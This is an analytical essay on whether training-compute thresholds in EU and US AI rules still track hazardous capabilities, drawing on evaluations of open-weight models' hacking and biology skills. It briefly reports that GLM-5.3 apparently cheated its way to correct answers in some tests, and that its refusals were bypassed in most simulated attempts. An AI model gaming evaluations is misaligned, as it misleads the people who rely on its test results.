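A hazard may begin only above some absolute level of ability. In *5 Takes on Mythos*, foxphilip sees this effect in Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected organisations in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. General benchmarks can show how quickly the compute needed for a given score falls, but not which score is dangerous.

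### How far behind are open-weight models at hacking?

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' hacking skills since 2023 and published its first comparison of open and closed models in July 2026. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, ranging from novice level to work that requires over ten years of experience. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it.

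AISI also ran the models on simulated company networks. One has about 20 machines and requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. On that network, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released slightly less than seven months earlier. The lag was longer on this longer task, as would be expected when each step depends on the ones before it. AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because it has few such networks and because a model might stall from poor planning rather than a lack of hacking skill. In AISI's internal tests of open models from January to September 2025, the lag was six to ten months.

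In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) matched the model's hacking ability to that of a model from February 2026 and its overall ability to that of one from December 2025. GLM-5.2 came out in June, so it was about four months behind at hacking and six months behind overall.

Epoch AI found the opposite order, with open-weight models further behind on cyber than on general capabilities. Barry reported in October, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, matched the closed frontier's scores from six to seven months earlier. In May, Epoch AI had put the general lag at four months. Some of the difference may come from the date of measurement. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, count the six to seven months back from October, but Z.ai had planned to release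 the parameters at the end of August. If the count does start in October and the release went as planned, the lag at release was about five months.

A fourth comparison measures time horizons on hacking tasks. The researchers combined seven existing benchmarks with 291 new tasks, and ten professional hackers helped estimate how long people need for them, according to *Import AI 452*. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* gives a lag of 5.7 months for GLM-5, an earlier Z.ai model. Mozilla's corresponding figure for general software tasks is 4.4 months.

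| Comparison | Hacking lag (months) | General lag (months) |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 | Not tested |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 | 4 | 6 |
| Barry, GLM-5.3, against Epoch AI's general lag | 6 to 7 | 4 |
| Time horizons, GLM-5, against Mozilla's general lag | 5.7 | 4.4 |

The lag is longer for hacking than for general ability in two of the three comparisons and shorter in the third, by at most three months each time. Differences that small could come from the choice of tests. CAISI's general score includes a private programming test on which GLM-5.2 did poorly, while its main hacking tests are public, so developers could have tuned their models to them. The figures don't support a firm claim that hacking ability spreads faster or slower than general ability.

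Progress at the frontier supports the same conclusion. The time horizon for hacking has doubled every 9.8 months since 2019, but every 5.7 months for models released since 2024. For general software tasks, METR estimated a doubling time of about seven months between 2019 and 2025, and Mozilla's more recent estimate is 5.5 months. Models used to improve more slowly at hacking than at programming, but they now improve at both at about the same pace.

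### One rough estimate in FLOP

Lags are measured in months and thresholds in FLOP, but GLM-5 allows a rough conversion. Z.ai says the model has 40 billion active parameters and was pretrained on 28.5 trillion tokens. At the usual 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, that is about 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold of 10^25.

GLM-5 came out in February 2026, and a lag of 5.7 months would put the matched model's release in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5. Epoch AI's speculative estimate of GPT-5's training compute is 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP. If GPT-5 is the model GLM-5 matched, the compute needed for that level of hacking fell almost tenfold in about six months. Kimi K2.5 took about the same time to match GPT-5 on general scores.

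This comparison covers a single pair of models, and the lag probably comes from a trend line instead of a direct comparison with GPT-5. The FLOP count for GLM-5 also excludes post-training. Still, this is one of the few ways to link training compute to a hazardous skill, and it gives no sign that the compute needed for hacking falls more slowly than the compute needed for general benchmark scores.

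### The jump in building exploits

A lag can hide a large gap in the most dangerous skills. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes finding a flaw in software from building an exploit, a working attack that uses the flaw. It combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of them about exploits, into a single score. On that score, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

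The evidence is less clear for finding flaws. The number of publicly recorded serious flaws at 21 organisations was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May, as companies began to use Mythos Preview. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the work, so much of the rise could come from spending. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a widely used program that other AI tools had already checked. The start-up AISLE also reported that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Finding flaws may therefore have come to take little compute well before building exploits did.

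In July, the leading US models were far ahead of GLM-5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 at developing exploits. CAISI scored models by how far they got towards a full exploit for 41 real flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Mythos Preview scored 57%, GPT-5.5 41% and GLM-5.2 21%. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives Kimi K3 an overall hacking score of 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the top US models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that neither Kimi K3 nor GLM-5.2 completed a single full exploit, while the leading US models completed 20 of the 41.

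The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain this. A model trained on a stronger model's answers can learn only what those answers contain, and companies restrict help with building exploits more tightly than help with ordinary programming. If that is right, hazardous capabilities will spread more slowly than general ones while those restrictions hold.

The gap narrowed soon afterwards. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits without human help. They work at Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has an interest in showing that its release policy was wise. But Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion in its own tests. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000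 each, starting from security fixes that had not yet reached users. Epoch AI could not repeat this with Chrome.

An ability that Anthropic had kept from the public in April was therefore available for download within about five months, at least in a weaker form. GLM-5.3's scores need some caution, though, because the security company Irregular reportedly caught the model breaking instructions in some tests (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*).

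### More hacking skill from the same pretraining

GLM-5.3 came out about two months after GLM-5.2, and Z.ai changed nothing in pretraining between them. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the company's announcement: "Scaling post-training is all we did for GLM-5.3". A regulator who counts only pretraining would record the same FLOP for both models, although GLM-5.2 built no full exploits in CAISI's test and GLM-5.3 could attack a current browser.

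The hacking skill was partly deliberate. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai trained specifically for it, although the company called it "emergent". Hacking suits reinforcement learning because success can be checked automatically. If post-training took 20% as much compute as pretraining, a base model at 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP would reach 8.2 × 10^24, still below the EU's threshold of 10^25. It would pass the threshold only if post-training took about half as much compute as pretraining. Z.ai has not published how much compute it used for post-training.

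Longer attempts also improve hacking performance. When researchers reran the tasks that GPT-5.3 Codex had failed, with a budget of 10 million tokens each, its hacking time horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. In Whitfill and colleagues' relationship for software tasks, doubling compute lengthens the horizon by 37%, so this gain would match that from about 15 times more training compute. That relationship may not hold for hacking, but the gain is far larger than the small effect of extra reasoning on general index scores.

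Falling prices make long attempts affordable. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $15.17 per task for Claude Opus 4.6 and estimated $6.12 for GLM-5.2, which came out four months later. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. These are list prices, which depend on profit margins as well as computation. CyberScoop's *AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (2026) reports that researchers are increasingly worried about such cheaper models.

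### What models know about biology, and whether it helps novices

In biology, researchers have tested knowledge more than practical ability. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting, Medeiros et al., 2025) has 322 questions about practical problems in virus laboratories, many with images. Expert virologists with internet access correctly answered 22.1% of the questions they received, all from their own fields. OpenAI's o3 answered 43.8% correctly and beat 94% of the experts.

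Language models that do well on knowledge tests do not always help people in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks, some with language models and some with only the internet. In the language-model group, 5.2% finished the whole series, against 6.6% in the internet-only group, a difference easily explained by chance. The language-model group did better on four of the five individual tasks. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that the models raised success by a factor of about 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be a substantial benefit or a small handicap. The trial ran in mid-2025, and today's models are much stronger.

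Both studies centred on closed models. The only published comparison with an open model is rough. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the non-profit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 answered more sensitive biological questions than US models did, and in more detail. Because CAISI scored willingness and detail but not accuracy, this result shows weaker safeguards and does not measure skill.

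In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and Mythos Preview 92.9% on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level test of biology, chemistry and physics. The two models were 36 points apart at building exploits. GPQA is nearly saturated, which hides some of the gap between them, but the contrast fits the idea that models trained with less compute acquire textbook knowledge before they can do long, exacting work. If novices mainly lack practical skill, knowledge scores will overstate how fast the danger spreads.

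### Can developers filter the danger out?

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether a small model is safer when dangerous text is removed from its pretraining data. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters, some on data from which they had filtered text relevant to biological threats. The filtered models knew much less about the subject, with no measurable loss elsewhere. They also resisted relearning it when fine-tuned on up to 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed. Refusal training and other methods applied after pretraining failed after less than a tenth as much fine-tuning.

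For models trained with little compute, this experiment is the best evidence that a developer can keep a hazardous capability low while general scores rise. However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information that appeared in their prompt, for instance from a search tool. The experiment also does not show what a much larger fine-tuning effort would achieve, because 300 million tokens of fine-tuning on a model this size takes only about 10^19 FLOP.

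Filtering also does little to keep a threshold effective unless nearly all developers do it, and a developer below the threshold has no duty to filter. Safeguards added later are even weaker. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's refusals in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. AISI notes that anyone with a model's parameters can often remove its refusal training entirely.

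Hacking knowledge is harder to filter out than biology knowledge. A model needs largely the same knowledge to find flaws in code as to write good code, so a developer who removed it would lose much of what customers pay for.

### The lower line for biological models

The US executive order of October 2023 set its reporting threshold at 10^26 operations for most models and at 10^23 for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, the strings of letters that represent DNA, RNA or the amino acids in proteins. The order did not explain why it chose 10^23, but there are good reasons to set the threshold lower for these models than for others.

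A model trained on biological sequences has much less to learn. DNA has four letters and proteins are built from about 20 amino acids, so the vocabulary is tiny, and every token bears on biology. A general language model uses most of its compute on other subjects. If 0.1% of its training text concerned biology, a run of 10^26 FLOP would devote about 10^23 to the subject. A narrow model could then get the same amount of relevant training with a thousandth of the compute, though this comparison is crude because other text also teaches useful reasoning. AlphaFold 2, which transformed the prediction of protein shapes, took about 3 × 10^21 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate. That is more than the first AlphaFold's 10^20 but still about 30 times below the 10^23 threshold.

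Some newer models are well above the threshold. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute released in 2025, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. The usual estimate of six FLOP per parameter per letter puts its training compute at about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, or 22 times the threshold. Evo 2's developers left the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms out of the training data, and the model is poor at predicting such sequences.

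If the compute needed to match Evo 2 fell by 3× a year, it would drop below 10^23 FLOP after 34 months. At 10× a year, this would take 16 months. Neither rate comes from biological models, for which there is no established estimate. The experiments on small training budgets showed slow gains at this scale, but they used text. Biological models could improve faster than text models, because developers have spent less effort on them, or more slowly, because useful data are scarce.

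The lower threshold also applied only to models trained "primarily" on biological sequences. A general model trained on some biological data and much more text would have been subject to the 10^26 threshold instead.

### Faster or slower than general scores?

The case for thresholds losing coverage faster than general benchmarks suggest is strongest for hacking. Developers can train the skill after pretraining, check success automatically and get better results by allowing longer attempts. The lag AISI measured has shortened since 2025, and GLM-5.3 improved a great deal without new pretraining. The general rate of 10× to 20× a year is a reasonable estimate for hacking, though it may be too low.

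One argument that fixed thresholds lose coverage of hazardous capabilities more slowly than general benchmarks suggest is that the first models with those capabilities may be unusually large. Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos #3* attributes most of Mythos's jump in capability to a larger model and the time that had passed. If the first model with a dangerous ability used ten times the usual compute, and training efficiency improved 10× a year, a fixed threshold would cover the ability for an extra year. That extra coverage disappears if smaller developers can reproduce the ability through post-training, as Z.ai partly did.

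For biology, the rate for general benchmarks is a reasonable guide to how quickly models trained with less compute acquire expert knowledge. It can't be used to predict how soon those models will help a novice complete laboratory work, because the trial of 153 novices found no clear effect even with the strongest models of mid-2025. A threshold's lifetime is counted from the first training run that produces the capability, so it can't be measured until some model has a clear effect.

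Researchers could measure r directly for hacking. AISI kept its 70 tasks fixed to compare models over time, and it sorts them into four levels of difficulty. Someone with training compute estimates for the same models could plot the least compute that had reached each level by each date. The slope would be the first proper estimate of r for a hazardous skill.

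## Does training compute still predict a model's capability and risk?

A compute threshold is useful only if training compute is a reasonable guide to a model's capability and potential harm. Compute predicts capability well among models that one developer built in the same way, but much less well among models from different companies. Comparisons across years are misleading unless they account for release date.

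### Within one model family

When models use the same methods and data and differ only in size, capability depends almost entirely on compute. Whitfill and colleagues found that in the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, the logarithm of the time horizon rises almost linearly with the logarithm of compute. After a correction for models that used compute inefficiently, this relationship held reasonably well over about four orders of magnitude. Across the three Llama generations in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, ten times more compute raises the capability score by about 0.39 on average, which is how much the best models improve in about eight months.

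Llama 3.1 405B took about five times as much compute to train as Llama 3.1 70B. In Epoch AI's tests, it answered 51% of the GPQA Diamond science questions correctly, compared with 45% for the 70B model.

This supports Heim and Koessler's point that a developer who trains less to avoid a threshold gets a worse model. But regulators need to know whether one company's model is as capable as another's, and they rarely need to rank models within a family.

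### Across companies at one date

The largest study of this question is by Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* They collected training compute and scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They then fitted the equation

log-odds of score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + company effect + remainder

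The log-odds of a score is the natural logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. All else equal, a tenfold increase in compute raises a model's score from 50% to about 69%.

Compute explains 32% of the variation in scores across all the models and 45% among models from ten major developers. The developer explains 14% to 34%, depending on the sample, and features of the individual model explain another 32% to 47%.

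These shares are low given that models at the 95th percentile of compute used 1,321 times as much as models at the 5th. A regulator usually has a harder task, because the doubtful cases lie within about a factor of ten of the threshold.

Even among models from the same major developer, after allowing for release period, those at the 90th percentile of efficiency get 41 times more out of their compute than those at the 10th. In the equation, that gap raises an MMLU-Pro score from 50% to 78%, a larger gain than a tenfold increase in compute would give. Some of the gap may come from tuning models to the exam, since its questions are public.

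Mertens and colleagues see a much larger role for compute at the frontier. They attribute to compute 77% of the score of Llama 2 70B, the best model in their first period, and 88% of the score of GPT-4.5, the best in their last. These figures depend on a guess about GPT-4.5's training compute. In their data, the top model's compute grew nearly 5,000-fold from the first period to the last. Epoch AI's estimates, 8.1 × 10^23 FLOP for Llama 2 70B and 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP for GPT-4.5, give growth of about 470-fold. With that smaller increase, compute's contribution to the improvement in score would be more than a quarter smaller.

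### Across years

In the same regression, reaching a given MMLU-Pro score took 7.5 times less compute in the last period than in the first, a drop of roughly 3.5× a year. This estimate counts only progress that all developers shared. Mertens and colleagues also found that the compute of the smallest model from a major developer to score at least 15%, adjusted for guessing, had fallen 50-fold since January 2023, or at least 6× a year. With small developers included, it had fallen almost 8,000-fold.

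That 50-fold fall happened between about 10^23 and 10^21 FLOP, where experiments on pretraining loss found slow gains. Low thresholds may therefore not last as long as those experiments imply.

In Epoch AI's *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, scores on GPQA Diamond rise by about 12 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute above 10^24 FLOP. Scores on MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, rise by 17 points, with much more noise. Both tests show the same shift, as newer models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Microsoft's Phi-4 beat older ones that used the same amount of compute.

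Some evidence points to a more stable relationship between compute and capability. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses thousands of open-weight models and six benchmarks to estimate the best scores, rather than the average, that finished models reach for a given amount of pretraining compute. It fits a curve that 98% of models should fall below. The curve rises steadily with compute, whereas larger raw pretrained models often score worse than smaller ones. At 10^24 FLOP, the curve reaches 56% on MMLU-Pro and 54% on MATH Level 5.

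They then checked whether a curve fitted to one period still held for models released in the next. It did on four of the six benchmarks, but the mathematics curve kept rising. Each check looked only about three months ahead, though. If r is 10, the compute needed falls by a factor of 1.8 in three months, which corresponds to about three points on GPQA at Epoch AI's rate. A test this short could easily miss a steady decline.

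Training compute is still useful to a regulator as a guide to the upper limit of a model's capability. A developer with 10^24 FLOP may build a poor model or a good one, but that much compute limits how good the model is likely to be with the methods available at the time.

### GPT-5 beat GPT-4.5 with less compute

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train, about a sixth of GPT-4.5's 3.8 × 10^26. GPT-5 nevertheless scored 150.0 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, while GPT-4.5 scored 137.7. On the *Rosetta Stone* scale, GPT-5 is 0.56 ahead, which is a year's normal progress at the frontier. If the two models had used equally good methods, GPT-5 would have been about 0.3 behind.

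Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the decrease to post-training. Before reasoning models, most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. In a rough example, GPT-4.5 needed $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training. With the new reasoning methods, $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training would give equal overall performance.

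OpenAI could in principle have applied those methods to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks this would have taken too long, because experiments on a model of that size are slow and expensive and the right training data takes time to make. OpenAI was also under pressure from competitors. Epoch AI analyst Josh You believes OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller Anthropic model, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

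GPT-5 fits a wider pattern. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times GPT-4's compute, while the compute used in the largest training runs grew 5× a year. The largest models were therefore often not the best, which undermines the claim in Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* that frontier language models "have consistently been those trained with the most compute".

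A threshold of 10^25 FLOP covers both GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. A threshold of 10^26 would have covered GPT-4.5 and missed the stronger model.

The comparison covers only the final training run. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop in total, including experiments, because OpenAI's projected spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

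### What weakens the link

Reinforcement learning weakens the link between training compute and capability most while it uses little compute, because tripling that small amount adds about as much capability as tripling pretraining. Its share of compute can't stay that small indefinitely. Epoch AI cites an estimate that post-training compute can grow tenfold every four months, which would take it from 1% of pretraining compute to 100% in eight months. After that, more reinforcement learning would noticeably raise total training compute, so compute and capability should track each other more closely again, as long as the regulator counts post-training.

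Mixture-of-experts designs and better use of data also raise capability at the same compute. DeepSeek LLM 67B, from January 2024, took 8 × 10^23 FLOP to train and scored 21% on GPQA Diamond, no better than guessing. Four months later, DeepSeek-V2 took 10^24 FLOP, only a quarter more, and scored 42%. It used 21 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 8.1 trillion tokens, while the older model used all 67 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 2 trillion.

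Sparse designs explain only part of the gap between the largest models and the most efficient ones. A commenter on the LessWrong discussion *How to update if pre-training is dead* estimates that mixture-of-experts, a sparse design, gave DeepSeek's updated R1 about twice as much effective compute. That still left GPT-4.5 with 70 to 140 times as much, yet R1 scored higher on ECI. Reasoning training probably accounts for most of the difference.

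Finally, much of the evidence is missing. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, with a 90% interval from 8.2 × 10^24 to 4.4 × 10^25, so outsiders can't be sure that even this much-studied model passed the EU's threshold. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* notes that compute data is much scarcer for closed models, especially recent ones. The measured correlation therefore comes mostly from open models, and nobody outside the companies knows whether it is stronger or weaker for the best closed models.

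Regulators are better placed than researchers because developers above a threshold must report to them. But Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the EU relies on the developers' own figures and has no independent technical way to check them.

### Hooker's objection

In the best-known critique, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab Cohere For AI, concludes that thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" because the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly. Researchers also have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale. Hooker adds that no government has justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over some other number.

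Much of the evidence against compute as a predictor of capability consists of small models outperforming large ones. Aya 23 8B easily outperforms BLOOM 176B despite having 4.5% as many parameters, and the best score of any model with up to 13 billion parameters on a public leaderboard roughly doubled in two years, from 39% to 77%. These comparisons somewhat overstate how poorly compute predicts capability, because training compute depends on the amount of training data as well as the number of parameters. Meta's Llama 3 8B has about a ninth as many parameters as Llama 2 70B but was trained on far more text, so the two took nearly the same compute (7.2 × 10^23 and 8.1 × 10^23 FLOP).

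Hooker's broader argument has held up well. Hooker warned that training FLOP don't capture gains from longer reasoning, synthetic data and other methods that need little training compute, and reasoning models arrived within months. Data from Mertens and colleagues also support the claim that compute alone poorly predicts a particular model's capability.

Hooker's remedies are less convincing as replacements. One is a threshold that adjusts automatically to a percentile of the models released that year. This would keep the number of covered models manageable, but the threshold would rise with training budgets, so models with a fixed dangerous ability would fall below it even sooner. The other is an index that combines several measures of risk. Performance can't be measured until a model exists, so a regulator could not use the index to decide in advance which training runs to watch.

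### Heim and Koessler's reply

Heim and Koessler agree that compute is "a very crude proxy for risk". Compute correlates imperfectly with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. If, for example, each correlation were 0.8 and nothing else connected compute to risk, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.8³, or about 0.51, and compute would explain only about a quarter of the variation in risk.

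Proponents of compute thresholds argue that training compute predicts risk well enough to serve as a first filter. In their view, a developer whose model crosses the threshold should have to notify the government and evaluate the model, and the evaluation should decide which safety measures it needs. A rough measure can justify these light duties, but more demanding ones need a more accurate measure. Other laws also rely on rough measures. The EU's Digital Services Act applies its strictest duties to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users, since user numbers are easy to count and roughly track how much harm a platform could do.

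Heim and Koessler criticise Hooker for misdescribing how existing rules use thresholds. Under the AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is only presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and its developer can argue that it poses no systemic risk. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as data quality and number of users.

Two of Heim and Koessler's predictions have held up poorly. They expected any break between compute and capability to be gradual, and they thought post-training was unlikely to let models match others pretrained with orders of magnitude more compute. In January 2026, Kimi K2.5 matched Grok 4 with 86 times less compute, although xAI had used compute heavily. Heim and Koessler's argument for using compute as a filter still holds, but the filter misses more than they expected. Ansari rejects the claim that training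 compute determines capability at the frontier but still considers thresholds useful for pre-screening models.

### How many mistakes can a filter make?

Epoch AI's GPQA results allow a small test. The table covers fifteen models released between June 2023 and July 2024 for which Epoch AI gives both a score and a compute estimate. Four have estimates above 10^25 FLOP: GPT-4, GLM-4, Mistral Large and Llama 3.1 405B.

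| Score the regulator cares about | Models that reach it | Of these, above 10^25 | Missed (below 10^25) | Above 10^25 but below the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33%, GPT-4's own score | 10 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 40% | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

The filter does no better than chance at finding models that score 40%, since four models picked at random would also include about one of them. A regulator looking only for the best model would find it with the filter, but would also review three other models unnecessarily. The sample is small and exam scores don't measure danger, but these results suggest that a filter's usefulness depends on which models the regulator wants to find.

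With the threshold at 10^24 instead, the regulator would cover eleven of the fifteen models, including every model that scored 33% or more. Whether this is worthwhile depends on two quantities: the cost c of reviewing a model and the value V of finding one that matters. Lowering a threshold pays if

V × (extra models that matter) > c × (extra models covered)

For the 40% score, lowering the threshold to 10^24 FLOP adds seven models, three of which matter, so the change is worthwhile if finding one that matters is worth more than about 2.3 reviews. If only one in a hundred extra models mattered, finding it would have to be worth more than a hundred reviews. That is plausible if the danger is a large-scale attack and the review is a short form, but much less so if the review requires months of testing. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that the computing for a 10^25 FLOP training run cost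 about $7 million, so a notification adds little to the total cost.

Besides notification, the AI Act requires developers of covered models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft, so c is not small. The number of reviews will also grow. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028.

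Wrongly excluding a model is harder to correct than wrongly including one. A developer above the threshold can ask for an exemption and has a strong incentive to do so, but the Commission can designate a model below the threshold only if it learns what the model can do. Many false positives are therefore acceptable if the duties are light, but false negatives are acceptable only if someone also tests models below the threshold. That testing becomes more important each year as training becomes more efficient.

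### Equal compute, unequal risk

Even a perfect measure of capability would leave much of the risk unexplained. Hooker gives the example of two models trained with the same number of FLOP, only one of which has had safety training. Both fall on the same side of any compute threshold, but the model with safety training is much less likely to help someone who asks for something dangerous.

A model's risk also depends on how people get access to it, which its training compute does not reflect. A company that runs a model on its own servers can monitor users, refuse requests and withdraw the model, but it can do none of this once it has published the parameters.

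Risk also depends on how a model is deployed. Hooker notes that most products combine a model with other software, and that a model with access to tools or other models can do more than it can alone. A fault in a widely used model also affects more people. Heim and Koessler suggest combining compute with user numbers to find the most widely used models, and with capability evaluations to find the most capable ones.

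Models with the same overall capability can also have different dangerous skills. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* finds that Anthropic's models tend to do better on a programming test than their general scores predict, and worse on a test of identifying where photographs were taken. A general score would not show that one of two equally ranked models is much better at writing attack software.

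More capability can reduce some risks. Heim and Koessler observe that a more accurate and robust model makes fewer mistakes and is harder to trick, though people also trust it with more important work. They say it is currently impossible to tell which effect is larger.

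## How have the 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP thresholds of 2023 aged?

On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required companies to report to the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. In early December, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on the AI Act, which set a threshold of 10^25 operations.

The best-known model at the time was OpenAI's GPT-4, released that March. OpenAI has never published its training compute, but Epoch AI estimates it at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, based on the hardware and the length of the run. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* lists GPT-4 as the first model above 10^25. Google's Gemini Ultra, announced in December, used about 5 × 10^25. The EU's threshold was therefore about half of GPT-4's compute. The US threshold was about five times GPT-4's compute and twice Gemini Ultra's, and no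 known model had reached it.

Officials said more about why they used compute than about why they chose these numbers. The European Commission's *Recital 111* page describes 10^25 as an "initial threshold", which lawmakers wanted the Commission to adjust for better algorithms and more efficient hardware, and to supplement with benchmarks. They also wanted thresholds to be strong predictors of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk. The American order told the Secretary of Commerce to define which models companies had to report and to update the definition regularly, and 10^26 applied only until the Secretary had done so. Neither text explains why its number was chosen, which was one of Hooker's complaints.

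President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before anyone had released a model known to exceed 10^26 FLOP. The first was xAI's Grok 3, released the following month, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). xAI must have done most of the training while the order was still in force. The Biden administration had also used 10^26 FLOP in its AI Diffusion Framework, a set of export controls issued in January 2025, which the Trump administration dropped in May.

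### The EU's threshold in December 2026

The EU's threshold has not changed. Under the law as it stood on 27 July 2026, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is still presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and so to pose systemic risk (European Commission, *Article 51*). That text includes the changes made by the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that came into force the same day. The regulation postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems by 12 to 16 months and added two banned practices (*Digital Omnibus on AI*). It also expanded the enforcement role of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). By that date, the Commission had not changed the threshold by delegated act either, which would let it amend parts of the law without a full legislative procedure, and there has been no news of such an act since.

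The duties for developers began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine them since 2 August 2026. Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so the rules do not yet fully apply to GPT-4 and its contemporaries.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to count compute. They are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. As a rule, developers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities.

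| Counts towards 10^25 | Does not count |
|---|---|
| Pretraining, fine-tuning and anything else that updates the parameters | Evaluations and safety testing |
| Writing private synthetic data, including samples the developer throws away | Writing synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training any existing parameters that the developer starts from or merges in | Training the larger model that a distilled model learns from |
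| | Training reward models and other auxiliary models |
| | Failed experiments and exploratory research |

If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. By the same reasoning, the compute for the many attempts a model generates during reinforcement learning probably counts too, though the guidelines don't mention it. An operation in a low-precision number format counts as much as any other. Estimates may be off by up to 30%, so a developer that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP could have used 1.04 × 10^25.

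Excluding the larger model's training compute matters most for coverage loss. In the earlier example of a distilled model pretrained at half the threshold, the total is about 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP without that compute and more than 10^26 with it.

Ansari cites Pistillo and Villalobos, who identified four ways to build a highly capable model below a training threshold: fine-tuning a smaller pretrained model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding an existing model, and using much more compute for each answer. The rules close much of the first three routes by requiring a developer that starts from existing parameters to count the compute that went into them, but they don't count the compute used for answers.

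The Commission also treats everything a developer does to a model after its main pretraining run starts, including work after release, as work on the same model. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 share their pretraining, so under this rule they are one model, and the compute for both rounds of post-training counts toward the same total. A model just under the threshold can cross it months after release, and the developer then has two weeks to notify the Commission.

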